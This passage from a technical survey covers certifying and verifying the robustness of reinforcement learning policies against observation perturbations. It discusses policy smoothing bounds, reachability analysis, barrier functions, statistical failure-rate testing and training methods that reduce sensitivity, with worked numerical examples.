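Wu, Li and colleagues argue that $N$ is usually small because real attackers can alter only a few steps, but their own analysis assumes an attacker who can alter every step. A better solution is to make $\alpha$ smaller, which reduces the radius only slightly. With 500 copies, reducing $\alpha$ to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius from 0.22 to 0.19 and raises the overall confidence for 1,000 states to 99.9%.

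### Why proofs for single steps don't add up

Suppose a policy runs for 100 steps without an attack, and researchers certify its action at every step except the tenth. The certification rate is 99%, but the guarantee for the episode covers only the first nine steps. If an attacker changes the action at step ten, the agent may enter states that weren't part of the original run, where the 90 certificates for the later steps don't apply.

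If all 100 actions are certified and the environment is deterministic, the attacker can't change the run, so the return is also guaranteed. In a random environment, the same policy may visit other states on the next run, even without an attack.

Requiring a proof for every step is also stricter than necessary. Many wrong actions are harmless, and a direct bound on the total reward can hold even when the policy takes them.

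### Bounding the total reward

CROP includes methods for bounding both single actions and total reward. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) and *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the ReCePS method, take different approaches. The methods make different assumptions about how much the attacker can change.

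| Method | Attacker's budget | What it bounds | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP, sampled episodes | $\varepsilon$ at every step | Mean or percentile of the return | The attacker can't react during the episode |
| CROP, tree search | $\varepsilon$ at every step | Lowest return from one starting state | The environment must be deterministic |
| Policy smoothing | $B$ for the whole episode, divided as the attacker likes | Expected return, or the chance of reaching a given return | The bound is weak if the attacker can change many steps substantially |
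| ReCePS | A total for the whole episode | Expected return | The derivation assumes that only the first observation changes |

Policy smoothing adds one random draw of noise to each new observation and lets the policy act on the result. The attacker's changes $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ must satisfy $\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \le B$. If the policy reaches some target return with probability $p$ when there is noise but no attack, then

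$$P(\text{target reached under attack}) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the formula for a single decision, applied to the whole episode instead of one action. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games with noise of $\sigma = 0.2$. An attacker with a total budget of 0.2 can't reduce the agent's chance of winning below 74%. With a budget of 0.4, the guarantee falls to 36%.

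The proof is harder than for a single decision because the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has drawn, and the attacker can use this to choose later changes. The noisy observations under attack are then no longer a shifted copy of the originals, so the standard proof fails. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound still holds, because even in the worst case the attacker can do no better than to use the entire budget on the first observation. They also constructed a one-step game in which the bound is exact. In most real tasks, however, attacking only the first observation would be a poor strategy.

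Applying the formula to every possible target gives a lower bound on the expected return. Suppose an agent scores at least 100 points in 99% of noisy episodes and at least 200 in 80%. Its expected score is at least $99 + 80 = 179$. If $B$ is half of $\sigma$, the two probabilities under attack are at least 96.6% and 63.4%, so the expected score is at least 160.

Kumar and colleagues calculated such bounds from 10,000 episodes per policy. In CartPole and a one-point version of Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed rewards were higher than the rewards undefended agents earned under attack. When attacked, the smoothed agents earned much more than their guaranteed rewards, but the researchers could not tell whether the bounds were loose or the attack was weak.

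The guarantees got worse in longer games, partly because an attacker who can change every observation by $\varepsilon$ has a total budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ over $H$ steps. The common Atari budget of 1/255 per pixel corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.33 for an 84 × 84 image, and to 3.3 over 100 frames. To guarantee a 50% chance of winning under such an attack, an agent that wins 95% of noisy games would need noise with a standard deviation of about 2. That is twice the full range from black to white, and few agents could play well with that much noise. Policy smoothing is therefore much better suited to attackers with a small total budget than to the attacks in most Atari studies.

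### CROP's episode bounds and tree search

CROP's bound on the mean return subtracts a penalty for the attack, based on a Lipschitz constant for the return as a function of all the noise in an episode. The constant depends on the largest and smallest returns the game allows, which makes the bound very loose. For the agent that wins 95% of its games, the guaranteed win rate with a total budget of 0.2 would be 15% instead of 74%.

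The percentile bound is tighter. If $\varepsilon\sqrt{H} = \sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. Wu, Li and colleagues say that these two bounds don't apply to an attacker who adapts during the episode. Kumar and colleagues' theorem does cover adaptive attackers, and it leads to the same percentile formula when $B = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$.

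CROP's tree search handles uncertified states. It uses the policy that averages value estimates over noisy copies. At each state, the search finds the actions the attacker could make the policy choose, simulates each one, and repeats the process from the resulting states. The lowest return among all branches is a lower bound on the policy's return under attack, at the confidence level discussed above.

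On Freeway, this bound often equalled the return under an actual attack, so it could not have been tighter. On Pong, it was above zero only for small amounts of noise and weak attacks.

The search can also take exponential time. If an attacker can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, the search may have to explore about a million branches. Skipping branches that can't lower the bound helps, but the method is still unsuitable for long episodes or large numbers of actions.

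### ReCePS and risk-averse objectives

An attack can change the probability of each possible episode. ReCePS computes the lowest expected return over all such changes that stay within a set distance of the unattacked case, measured by a divergence such as total variation distance. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver can find the true minimum. The expected returns it uses come from sampled episodes.

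Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended this method in September 2026 to users who care about bad outcomes as well as the average. They replace the expected return with the exponential utility

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta < 0$$

where $G$ is the return. A more negative $\beta$ means greater risk aversion. With $\beta = -0.1$, a policy that always earns 10 has a utility of 10. One that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability has the same average but a utility of only 5.7.

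Their method rewrites the worst-case problem as a search over two numbers. It chooses these numbers using a small sample of noisy episodes, then calculates the bound from a larger sample with a margin for sampling error. Like ReCePS, it assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' theorem justifies this assumption for Euclidean budgets. The theorem also covers budgets that limit the sum of the absolute changes, since the Euclidean size of a change is never larger than that sum. For norms closer to the max norm, spreading changes over many steps could do more harm than changing only the first observation.

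Li, Panda and Xiang trained policies with different levels of risk aversion for Lunar Lander, CartPole and a task of deciding when to repair a machine. Greater risk aversion in training first raised the certified bound and then lowered it. In Lunar Lander, the bound rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The pattern appeared whether they measured the bound by expected return or by risk-averse utility.

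They explain the pattern with the machine task, where a repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, and they say this makes its decisions less likely to change when the wear reading is wrong. But a policy that repairs above some level of wear always has a point at which a small error switches the decision. More likely, repairing earlier moves this point to a level of wear at which the machine is still unlikely to break down, so a mistake costs less. Too much risk aversion leads to unnecessary repairs.

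The bound depends only on the policy's returns under random noise, the amount of noise and the attacker's budget. It is calculated by assuming that an attack makes the worst episodes more common, so any training that improves those episodes can raise the bound. The result is good evidence that moderate risk aversion improves these certificates, but it doesn't show that the policies became less sensitive to their inputs.

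The gains at large budgets need particular caution. In Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets ranged up to 1. By the paper's formula, a budget of 0.2 allows a total variation distance of 0.95. At larger budgets, the certificate allows almost any distribution of returns, so a valid bound can hardly be higher than the return of the policy's worst possible episode.

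### The certificate belongs to the smoothed policy

A smoothing certificate applies only if the policy acts on noisy inputs when deployed, and the noise can make the policy much worse at its task. Ahmed's May 2026 path-finding study shows this with four simulated robots that had to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid, each seeing only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Ahmed trained the policies in several ways and compared their success with the average certified radius of their smoothed versions. In the table, "worst attack" means the lowest success rate across 21 tests with attacks or sensor faults.

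| Training | Success, no attack | Success, worst attack | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Training against attacks | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| The same, with a term that enlarges the radius | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Training against attacks, then enlarging the radius in a separate step | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The success rates are for the policies without smoothing. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.10$ reduced each policy's success rate without an attack to about 65%. Ahmed therefore recommends using the unsmoothed policies, which the certificates don't cover, and treats the radius only as a rough indicator of how smooth a policy is.

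The radius can be misleading even as an indicator, because a stable action can still be wrong. The policy with the largest radius had the worst results in both success columns.

The certified changes were also much smaller than those made by the attacks. Each robot's observation has 75 inputs, so a Euclidean radius of 0.141 guarantees protection against max-norm changes of only up to 0.016. The largest changes made by the attacks were at least 0.20.

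Smoothing reduces performance more in some tasks than in others. In the CROP study, Freeway policies could tolerate noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.0, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited most Pong policies. Path-finding may be difficult because its inputs are all 0 or 1, so the noise produces values that never occur in normal use. Kumar and colleagues added noise during training as well, which probably made their agents less sensitive to it. But some of Ahmed's training methods also used noisy inputs, and success still fell to about 65%.

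### Reward bounds and safety

A policy with a guaranteed average reward can still cause collisions. In Everett and colleagues' collision-avoidance task, the robot earned 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for running out of time. An average reward of 0.75 could mean that the robot never collided but ran out of time in 25% of episodes, or that it collided in 20% of episodes and reached its goal in the rest.

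Some of the same methods can certify safety directly. CROP's tree search could check every branch for a collision instead of looking for the lowest return. If it found none, the policy would avoid collisions under every allowed attack when started from the same state, at the stated confidence. The restrictions on the environment and episode length would still apply.

Policy smoothing can also bound the probability of a collision, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem applies to any yes-or-no property of an episode. If a noisy policy avoids collisions in 99% of episodes and the attacker's budget is half of $\sigma$, the policy avoids them in at least 96.6% of episodes under attack.

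Guaranteeing a high level of safety takes far more test episodes. For a guarantee that at least 99.9% of episodes will be collision-free under any attack with a budget of $\sigma$, the policy must collide in no more than about one in 46,000 noisy episodes when there is no attack. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 139,000 test episodes without a collision.

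## Checking whole trajectories before deployment

Before deploying a policy, engineers can examine it and its environment as one system. They can prove that no allowed starting state or sensor error leads to an unsafe state, or run many episodes and calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

### Calculating every reachable state

Reachability analysis starts with the set of all allowed starting states, $X_0$, and works forward one step at a time. Suppose $f$ gives the next state and every observation is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The next set must then satisfy

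$$X_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(s, \pi(s+e)) : s \in X_t,\ \lVert e \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that many steps, whatever errors occur within the tolerance. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that calculating the exact sets is generally intractable for neural networks in nonlinear environments. Verifiers therefore calculate larger sets that are certain to contain them. If one of these larger sets includes an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the policy may never reach that state.

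A braking example shows how the excess builds up. A cart rolls towards a wall and should stop 1 m away from it. At each step it moves half the measured distance to its stopping point, so it slows down as it gets closer. If $x$ is the true distance to the wall in metres and the reading is wrong by $e$, the next distance is

$$x' = x - 0.5\,(x + e - 1) = 0.5x + 0.5 - 0.5e$$

The cart starts 9 to 11 m from the wall, and readings can be wrong by up to 10 cm in either direction. A simple verifier computes the range of possible movements, then subtracts it from the range of possible positions. This treats position and movement as independent, so it includes impossible cases, such as a cart at 9 m making the movement the policy would choose at 11 m.

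| Step | True range of distances (m) | Calculated range (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
| 1 | 4.95 to 6.05 | 3.95 to 7.05 |
| 2 | 2.93 to 3.58 | 0.88 to 5.63 |
| 3 | 1.91 to 2.34 | −1.49 to 5.74 |

The cart never gets closer than 0.9 m, but by the third step the calculated range includes a crash. Dividing the starting range into four equal parts and analysing each separately delays this false alarm by only one step. Even an exactly known starting position leads to a false alarm at step seven, because each reading adds uncertainty.

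A better verifier carries the formula for $x'$ from step to step, which preserves the link between position and movement. In this example, it computes the exact ranges. For a nonlinear system, the formula is only approximate and needs a margin of error at each step, so the computed ranges still accumulate some excess width.

With several state variables, the shape of the calculated set causes further excess. If a square set of states turns by 45°, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. Drawing a new box after each of ten such turns multiplies the area by 1,024. Verifiers can reduce this growth, called the wrapping effect, by using more flexible shapes than boxes.

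### Proofs that allow for sensor error

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats the controller, the sensors and the vehicle as a single system, with sensor error as one of its inputs. The method works backwards from failure to calculate, for each state on a grid, how close the worst sequence of sensor errors could bring the vehicle to a failure.

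Researchers applied one method for checking whole trajectories to an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula used these estimates to steer. The researchers set error limits that covered 99.68% of the network's errors on test images. Within these limits, the aircraft always stayed on the runway for the 20 seconds they analysed. With limits that covered 99.7%, the original steering formula was no longer safe, but the method found other settings that were.

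The guarantee no longer holds if a single error exceeds the limit, although such an error wouldn't necessarily cause an accident. If the camera took ten pictures a second and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one error above the limit in 20 seconds would be about 47%. Errors in successive pictures probably aren't independent, so the true chance may be lower, but large errors would also tend to last longer.

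In a second study, a simulated rover steered around obstacles in the dark while its position estimate became less accurate. From every state on a grid, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the backward calculation found.

They also compared their method with NNV, a verifier that uses simpler sets, on a neural network steering the rover. The set of states that NNV couldn't prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over two and a half seconds. Their method avoids most of this growth, but it needs a grid over the whole state space, so it is practical only for systems with few variables.

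### What current verifiers can prove

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six verifiers on 12 tasks from a 2025 competition for neural network controllers. The tasks have 2 to 12 state variables and last 10 to 50 steps. The researchers' own verifier, CLIPPER, solved 10. CORA solved 8, immrax solved 7, and the other three solved 4 each.

Four tasks count as solved although the controller doesn't meet their requirements, because a verifier calculated the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that do hold. No verifier solved a quadrotor task with 12 variables or a spacecraft docking task with only four, so difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of variables. The 2026 competition also had 12 benchmarks (Sasaki et al., 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*).

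CLIPPER splits sets of states at intermediate steps as well as at the start. In two tests, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of pieces. The tests are of limited use for judging small sensor errors because the uncertainty is in the starting state and the motion, not in the observations. They also divide continuous motion into separate time steps, so the results don't cover collisions between steps.

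Some requirements concern the order of events, such as delivering a parcel before returning to a charger. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, but the verifier must then track progress through the requirement as well as the state, which can greatly increase the number of cases to check. Marzari and colleagues also note in their 2026 survey that there are still no standard benchmarks for proofs about whole trajectories of reinforcement learning policies.

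### Measuring the excess in VESPA

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) measured how the excess builds up when the policy is a decision tree instead of a neural network. A tree divides the state space into boxes and assigns one action to each. The verifier can therefore cut a box of reachable states exactly where the action changes, so only the calculation of the next state adds excess.

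In CartPole, the median excess added by one step was at most 0.02% of the set's width. This can still matter over many steps, because if a set slightly overlaps a neighbouring box, the verifier has to follow an extra piece of it under a different action. The researchers took the parts of the starting region that led to the first apparent failure and divided each into 16. In 16 of 21 cases, the verifier could then prove every piece safe for longer, so the small excesses had shortened the proofs.

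VESPA also uses failed proofs to improve a policy. It traces an apparent failure back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes from there. In CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. Earlier work on tree policies had reached 10. No policy reached 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs. The average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

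The results were better in MountainCarContinuous, where a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. This task has only two state variables. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a policy that provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every allowed start. The same procedure without the traced-back states succeeded in 46 runs.

Ordinary tests can miss rare failures. One CartPole policy earned a nearly perfect average return, but the verifier could not prove it safe. The researchers then simulated 100 million random starts and found 12 that led to failure. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of including such a start.

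These proofs assume exact observations and known, deterministic dynamics. Sensor error would probably shorten them, because more sets would overlap the boundaries between actions.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function can prove safety without following trajectories step by step. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive at every allowed starting state and negative at every unsafe state. The system is safe if no single step can take it from $h \ge 0$ to $h < 0$.

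For the braking cart, $h(x) = x - 0.9$ works. Even with the worst reading,

$$h(x') \ge 0.5\,h(x)$$

A cart that starts at least 0.9 m from the wall therefore never gets closer than 0.9 m, however long it runs. The simple verifier couldn't show this for even three steps.

A Lyapunov function shows that a system approaches its goal, whereas Lyapunov exponents measure how quickly nearby trajectories separate. For the cart, $V(x) = |x-1|$ is its distance from the stopping point, and $V(x') \le 0.5\,V(x) + 0.05$. So this distance keeps shrinking towards 10 cm, the largest distance that a constant sensor error could cause.

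Such a function is hard to find for a complex system. Researchers often train another neural network to represent it, but, as Marzari and colleagues point out in their survey, they then have to verify that network too.

### A barrier that corrects the policy

A barrier function can also correct a policy's actions as it runs. In continuous time, the usual condition is

$$\dot{h} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

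where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Let $h$ be a robot's distance from the edge of a safety zone as it drives straight towards it. Its speed can then be at most $\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and 2 m to go, the limit is 1 m/s. If the policy requests 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces this to 1 m/s, and it leaves a request for 0.8 m/s unchanged.

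In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025), Marzari, Trotti and colleagues built such a filter from maps of unsafe inputs. They collected observations that led to unsafe actions during training and used a sampling method, ε-ProVe, to map the unsafe regions around those observations. These regions help set how far the robot must stay from obstacles. When an action would break the barrier condition, the filter changes the forward and turning speeds as little as needed to satisfy it.

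With the filter, simulated TurtleBots and aquatic drones had no collisions in 100 test trajectories and reached their goals more often. On a real TurtleBot, the collision rate fell from 24.9% to zero over ten trajectories, and the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100%.

These results are more convincing than the theory behind them. In the published formula, the required distance from obstacles can grow as the robot moves away from an unsafe region, which seems backwards. ε-ProVe's maps can also miss small unsafe regions.

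The filter calculates the robot's margin from the detected position of the obstacle, so a sensor error that leads the policy to a wrong action can also make the calculated margin wrong. Engineers can make the barrier condition stricter to allow for a known maximum error. But Lin and colleagues note that if that maximum is large, there may be no barrier function that satisfies the stricter condition.

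### Estimating the failure rate from many runs

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for organisations that buy a policy but can't inspect it. The buyer only needs to send observations to the policy and receive its actions.

An episode counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a set budget. Checking only one of these conditions can miss failures. In SafetyPointGoal, a simulated robot drives to a target while avoiding hazards. In 10,000 episodes without noise, a PPO policy always reached the target but exceeded the safety budget 10.6% of the time. A policy could also stay within the budget by ending every episode early, without completing the task.

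CORE-RL then adds random noise, scaled to the range of each variable, to the observations, the actions or both at every step. The table shows failure rates in SafetyPointGoal with uniform noise on the observations only. TRPO is another training algorithm, and the Lagrangian versions of both algorithms penalise safety costs during training. Each figure comes from 10,000 episodes.

| Policy | No noise | Noise of 0.05 | Noise of 0.10 |
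|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6% | 25.5% | 31.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.8% | 40.5% | 64.0% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 24.1% | 27.7% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.9% | 25.2% | 48.3% |

The two policies trained with safety penalties failed least often without noise but most often at the highest noise level. Under noise, they failed mostly by not reaching the target. At a noise level of 0.10, they exceeded the safety budget in 13% and 17% of episodes, compared with 24% and 26% for the ordinary policies. Ranking the policies by safety costs alone would therefore have given a different order. The researchers trained only one policy with each algorithm, so these differences may not be typical of the algorithms.

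The kind of noise also matters. With normally distributed noise, PPO's failure rates rose to 29.0% and 45.8% at the same two levels. The researchers also tested bounded changes that they call adversarial, but changes of up to 0.06 left PPO's failure rate at about 11%. A real worst-case search should cause at least as many failures as uniform noise of 0.05 on the same scale. Either the attack was weak or the two scales differ, so this result is only weak evidence about robustness to an attacker.

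### From a failure count to a certified domain

The observed failure rate may be lower than the true one by chance. CORE-RL therefore uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for any number of independent episodes. If a policy fails in $k$ of $N$ episodes, the upper bound $p_{\max}$ is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p_{\max}^{\,j}\,(1-p_{\max})^{N-j} = \delta$$

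GS and colleagues test nine combinations of observation and action noise. To have 90% confidence in all nine bounds at once, they divide $\delta = 0.1$ by nine. PPO's 1,060 failures without noise then give an upper bound of 11.3%.

A policy passes at a given noise setting if its bound is at most 5%. The settings at which it passes make up its operational design domain, the conditions under which it counts as fit to operate.

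In SafetyPointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian passed with action noise of up to 0.10 when its observations were exact. It failed at an observation noise of 0.05, the lowest nonzero level tested. The policy's tolerance for sensor noise could therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 0.05, a range that includes the errors of many good sensors. Testing several levels in that range would make the domain much more useful.

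Results close to the 5% limit can also be confusing. In SafetyCarGoal, a similar task with a car, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed the test with no delay in its actions (4.6% observed failure rate) but passed with a delay of five steps (4.2%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

CORE-RL also gives a lower bound on average reward, but in these tests the bound was too loose to be of much use. In SafetyPointGoal without noise, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average reward of 21.7, and the bound was −278. The calculation assumes that episode rewards can span 20,000 points, so even 10,000 episodes leave a large margin of error.

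### How many episodes a claim needs

If a policy never fails in $N$ episodes, the Clopper–Pearson formula reduces to $(1-p_{\max})^N = \delta$. The number of episodes needed to support a maximum failure rate $p$ is therefore

$$N = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Maximum failure rate | Episodes without a failure, at 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
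| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |

At one minute per episode, 2.3 billion episodes would take about 4,400 years. Raising the confidence to 99% doubles every number in the table. By the same formula, ten trajectories without a collision, as in the real TurtleBot test, support only the claim that the collision rate is below 21%.

Each failure increases the number of episodes needed. To support a maximum failure rate of 5%, a test with one failure needs 77 episodes, one with ten failures needs 306, and one with 100 failures needs 2,275.

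GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by starting with a small test and adding episodes only if the policy still has a chance of passing. This makes it easier for a bad policy to pass unless the tester adjusts the bound. A policy with a true failure rate of 5% has a 9.9% chance of getting through 45 episodes without a failure. If the tester extends a failed test to 77 episodes and accepts one failure in total, the chance of passing rises to 14.5%. Testers can avoid this by deciding in advance when they will check the results and dividing $\delta$ among those checks.

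### What each approach can miss

A proof covers every starting state and every sequence of errors within the stated limits, including combinations that random tests would almost never produce. But it holds only for the mathematical model of the environment, so it no longer applies if the floor is more slippery than the model assumes or a sensor error exceeds its limit.

A statistical test needs no equations for the policy or the environment, so it can handle large networks and camera images. Its bound holds only for the starting states and noise that the testers sampled. For the CartPole policy that failed from 12 of 100 million starts, testers would need about 19 million episodes for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. That risk may be acceptable if starts are random, but an attacker who could choose the start could make the policy fail every time.

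Statistical tests in a simulator also depend on a model of the environment. In SafetyCarGoal, mild changes to the layout raised TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate from 4.6% to 18.9% and PPO's from 19.5% to 90.9%. Tests on a physical robot avoid the simulator's errors but are slower and riskier, and they still cover only the conditions in which the robot runs.

Engineers can combine the two approaches. They can measure sensor errors to choose realistic limits, prove safety within those limits, and use physical tests to look for problems the model leaves out. They then have to account for the chance that an error exceeds the limits, as in the taxiing example.

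### Policies with memory and teams of agents

A policy with memory is harder to verify because its action depends on past observations as well as the current one. Its hidden state becomes part of the system's state, so a robot with six state variables and a policy that stores 64 numbers form a system with 70 state variables.

Simple sets of hidden states also include many impossible histories, which can cause false alarms, just as the impossible movements did for the braking cart. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends reachability analysis to controllers with memory, using more flexible sets called hybrid zonotopes. Transformers raise another problem because they can take in histories of varying length.

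The number of possible joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, and one agent's mistake can change what all the others observe. The survey by Marzari and colleagues describes a simpler approach for cooperative teams, in which a verifier checks each agent separately and the team fails the check if any agent can break the safety rule. These checks can run in parallel, but the survey leaves open when they guarantee that the whole team is safe. For example, two robots could each follow a rule to enter only empty squares and still collide by entering the same square at the same time.

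Statistical testing works the same way for a team of robots or a policy with memory as for any other system, because testers only need to record whether each episode fails. However, the resulting bound applies only to the team they tested. If one vendor updates its robot, the other robots may encounter situations that never arose in the tests, so the whole team needs testing again.

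## Training policies to be less sensitive

If a policy fails its tests, or a verifier can't prove it safe, engineers can change how they train it. They can penalise differences in its outputs for nearby observations, limit the network's Lipschitz constant, or train the policy on observations altered to harm its performance. Each method can greatly reduce the damage from the input changes it targets. Whether the policy also becomes safer depends on what the task requires and which input changes the policy encounters in use.

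### Penalising different outputs for nearby observations

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss for the largest change in the policy's output within the perturbation ball:

$$L = L_{RL} + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big)\Big]$$

For PPO, $D$ is the KL divergence. A Q-learning policy always takes the top-scoring action $a^*$, so its penalty uses the value estimates instead:

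$$\max\Big\{\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} \big[Q(\tilde{s},a) - Q(\tilde{s},a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

This penalty reaches its minimum once $a^*$ leads every other action by at least $c$ at every nearby observation. Training can search for the worst observation with gradients, which may miss it, or use a verifier's output bounds, which may penalise output changes that no nearby observation can cause.

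On the simulated humanoid, the penalty raised the lowest average reward under five attacks from 884 to 6,074 with the search and to 4,690 with the bounds. It also raised the reward without an attack from 5,271 to more than 6,400 in both cases.

A very large weight $\kappa$ would push the policy towards the same action in every state, so researchers usually try several values. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust $\kappa$ during training. They raise it when an estimated bound on the loss under attack exceeds a chosen share of the return, and lower it otherwise.

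RADIAL, a related method, calculates the range of values each action could have as the input varies within the ball. It penalises overlap between two actions' ranges in proportion to the difference in their values, so overlap between actions with nearly equal values adds little to the penalty.

### Building the limit into the network

A penalty discourages sensitivity but doesn't guarantee a limit on it. Nie and colleagues use a network, SortRL, whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed a fixed value however the network is trained. Each unit adds an adjustable offset to each of its inputs, takes the absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, multiplies them by fixed weights such as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and adds the results. If no input changes by more than $\delta$, no sorted value does either. The weights add up to at most 1, so the unit's output also changes by at most $\delta$.

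This network is hard to train by reinforcement learning, so it learns to imitate an ordinary policy. Let $m$ be the score of the ordinary policy's action minus the best other score. The loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{imitation}} + L_{\text{margin}}, \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = \begin{cases} -m & \text{if } 0 \le m \le \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second term widens the lead until it reaches $\theta$. Since the certified radius is at least half the lead, a wider lead gives a stronger guarantee. In RoadRunner, under a gradient attack that changed each pixel by up to 5/255, SortRL scored 40,905, compared with 31,545 for the best earlier method and zero for an ordinary deep Q-network.

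When not under attack, SortRL lost a little reward in two simple control tasks, perhaps because its limit on sensitivity makes some useful policies impossible to represent. Imitation can also reduce safety, because if the ordinary policy makes a dangerous choice, training can make the new policy choose it more reliably.

### Training on worst-case observations

Adversarial training alters the observations while the policy learns. It aims for the policy with the highest return against the strongest adversary:

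$$\max_\pi \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t))$$

Simple forms of adversarial training, which attacks the policy's inputs during training, can fail badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the inputs at half of the training steps, a Hopper policy's reward without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174. A Pong policy trained in a similar way scored 10 instead of 21 without an attack, and still lost every point when attacked.

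Later methods alternate between training the adversary and the policy, which takes additional episodes. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the attack's strength to how critical each state seems, so the task remains solvable. The resulting policies were robust to a wider range of attack strengths than policies trained at one fixed strength, and still performed well without an attack.

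### A car that brakes too late

Lower sensitivity can cause a crash even when every sensor reading is exact. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², so it needs at least 6.25 m to stop. A policy that brakes fully once the obstacle is 7 m away stops the car with 75 cm to spare.

Now suppose training limits the policy's Lipschitz constant, so that braking can rise by only 1 m/s² for each metre the car advances. If the car still starts braking 7 m from the obstacle, it brakes at 1 m/s² at 6 m and 2 m/s² at 5 m, and it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

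By the usual measures, the second policy is much less sensitive. A 10 cm error in the distance reading changes its braking by at most 0.1 m/s², while the same error can switch the first policy between no braking and full braking. But if every reading is 10 cm too long, a car using the first policy still stops 65 cm short of the obstacle.

The second policy could stop in time if it started braking at 10.25 m. This works only if the sensor can detect obstacles at that distance, and it makes the car slow down for obstacles it could safely approach. Training can produce this earlier braking if the reward penalises crashes enough, but the sensitivity penalty does not encourage it.

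### Smoothness over time

A policy is smooth over time if its action changes little from one step to the next, and stable under input error if its action changes little when a reading is wrong. Some policies have only one of these properties. The robot in the earlier pillar example may pass the pillar smoothly on either side, even though a tiny input error can determine which side it takes. A policy that alternates between left and right at every time step, whatever its sensors read, is completely stable under sensor error but not at all smooth.

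A policy with a low Lipschitz constant produces smooth actions if its observations change slowly. But smooth actions on a normal run don't imply a low Lipschitz constant, because the policy could still be sensitive to changes in observations that didn't occur in that run.

Many methods for smoother control penalise both kinds of change. One called CAPS adds random noise to an observation and penalises the difference in action. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, argue that such artificial observations don't match the states a system really reaches. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could follow from the same previous state. A predictor $P$ estimates the next action from the previous state, and the policy's actual action should stay close to that estimate:

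$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda_S \lVert \pi(s_t) - P(s_{t-1}) \rVert^2 + \lambda_P \lVert P(s_{t-1}) - \pi(s_t) \rVert^2 + \lambda_T L_T$$

The two middle terms look alike, but the first adjusts only the policy and the second only the predictor. The last term penalises sudden changes of direction. If $u_t = a_{t+1} - a_t$ is the change in the action from one step to the next, then

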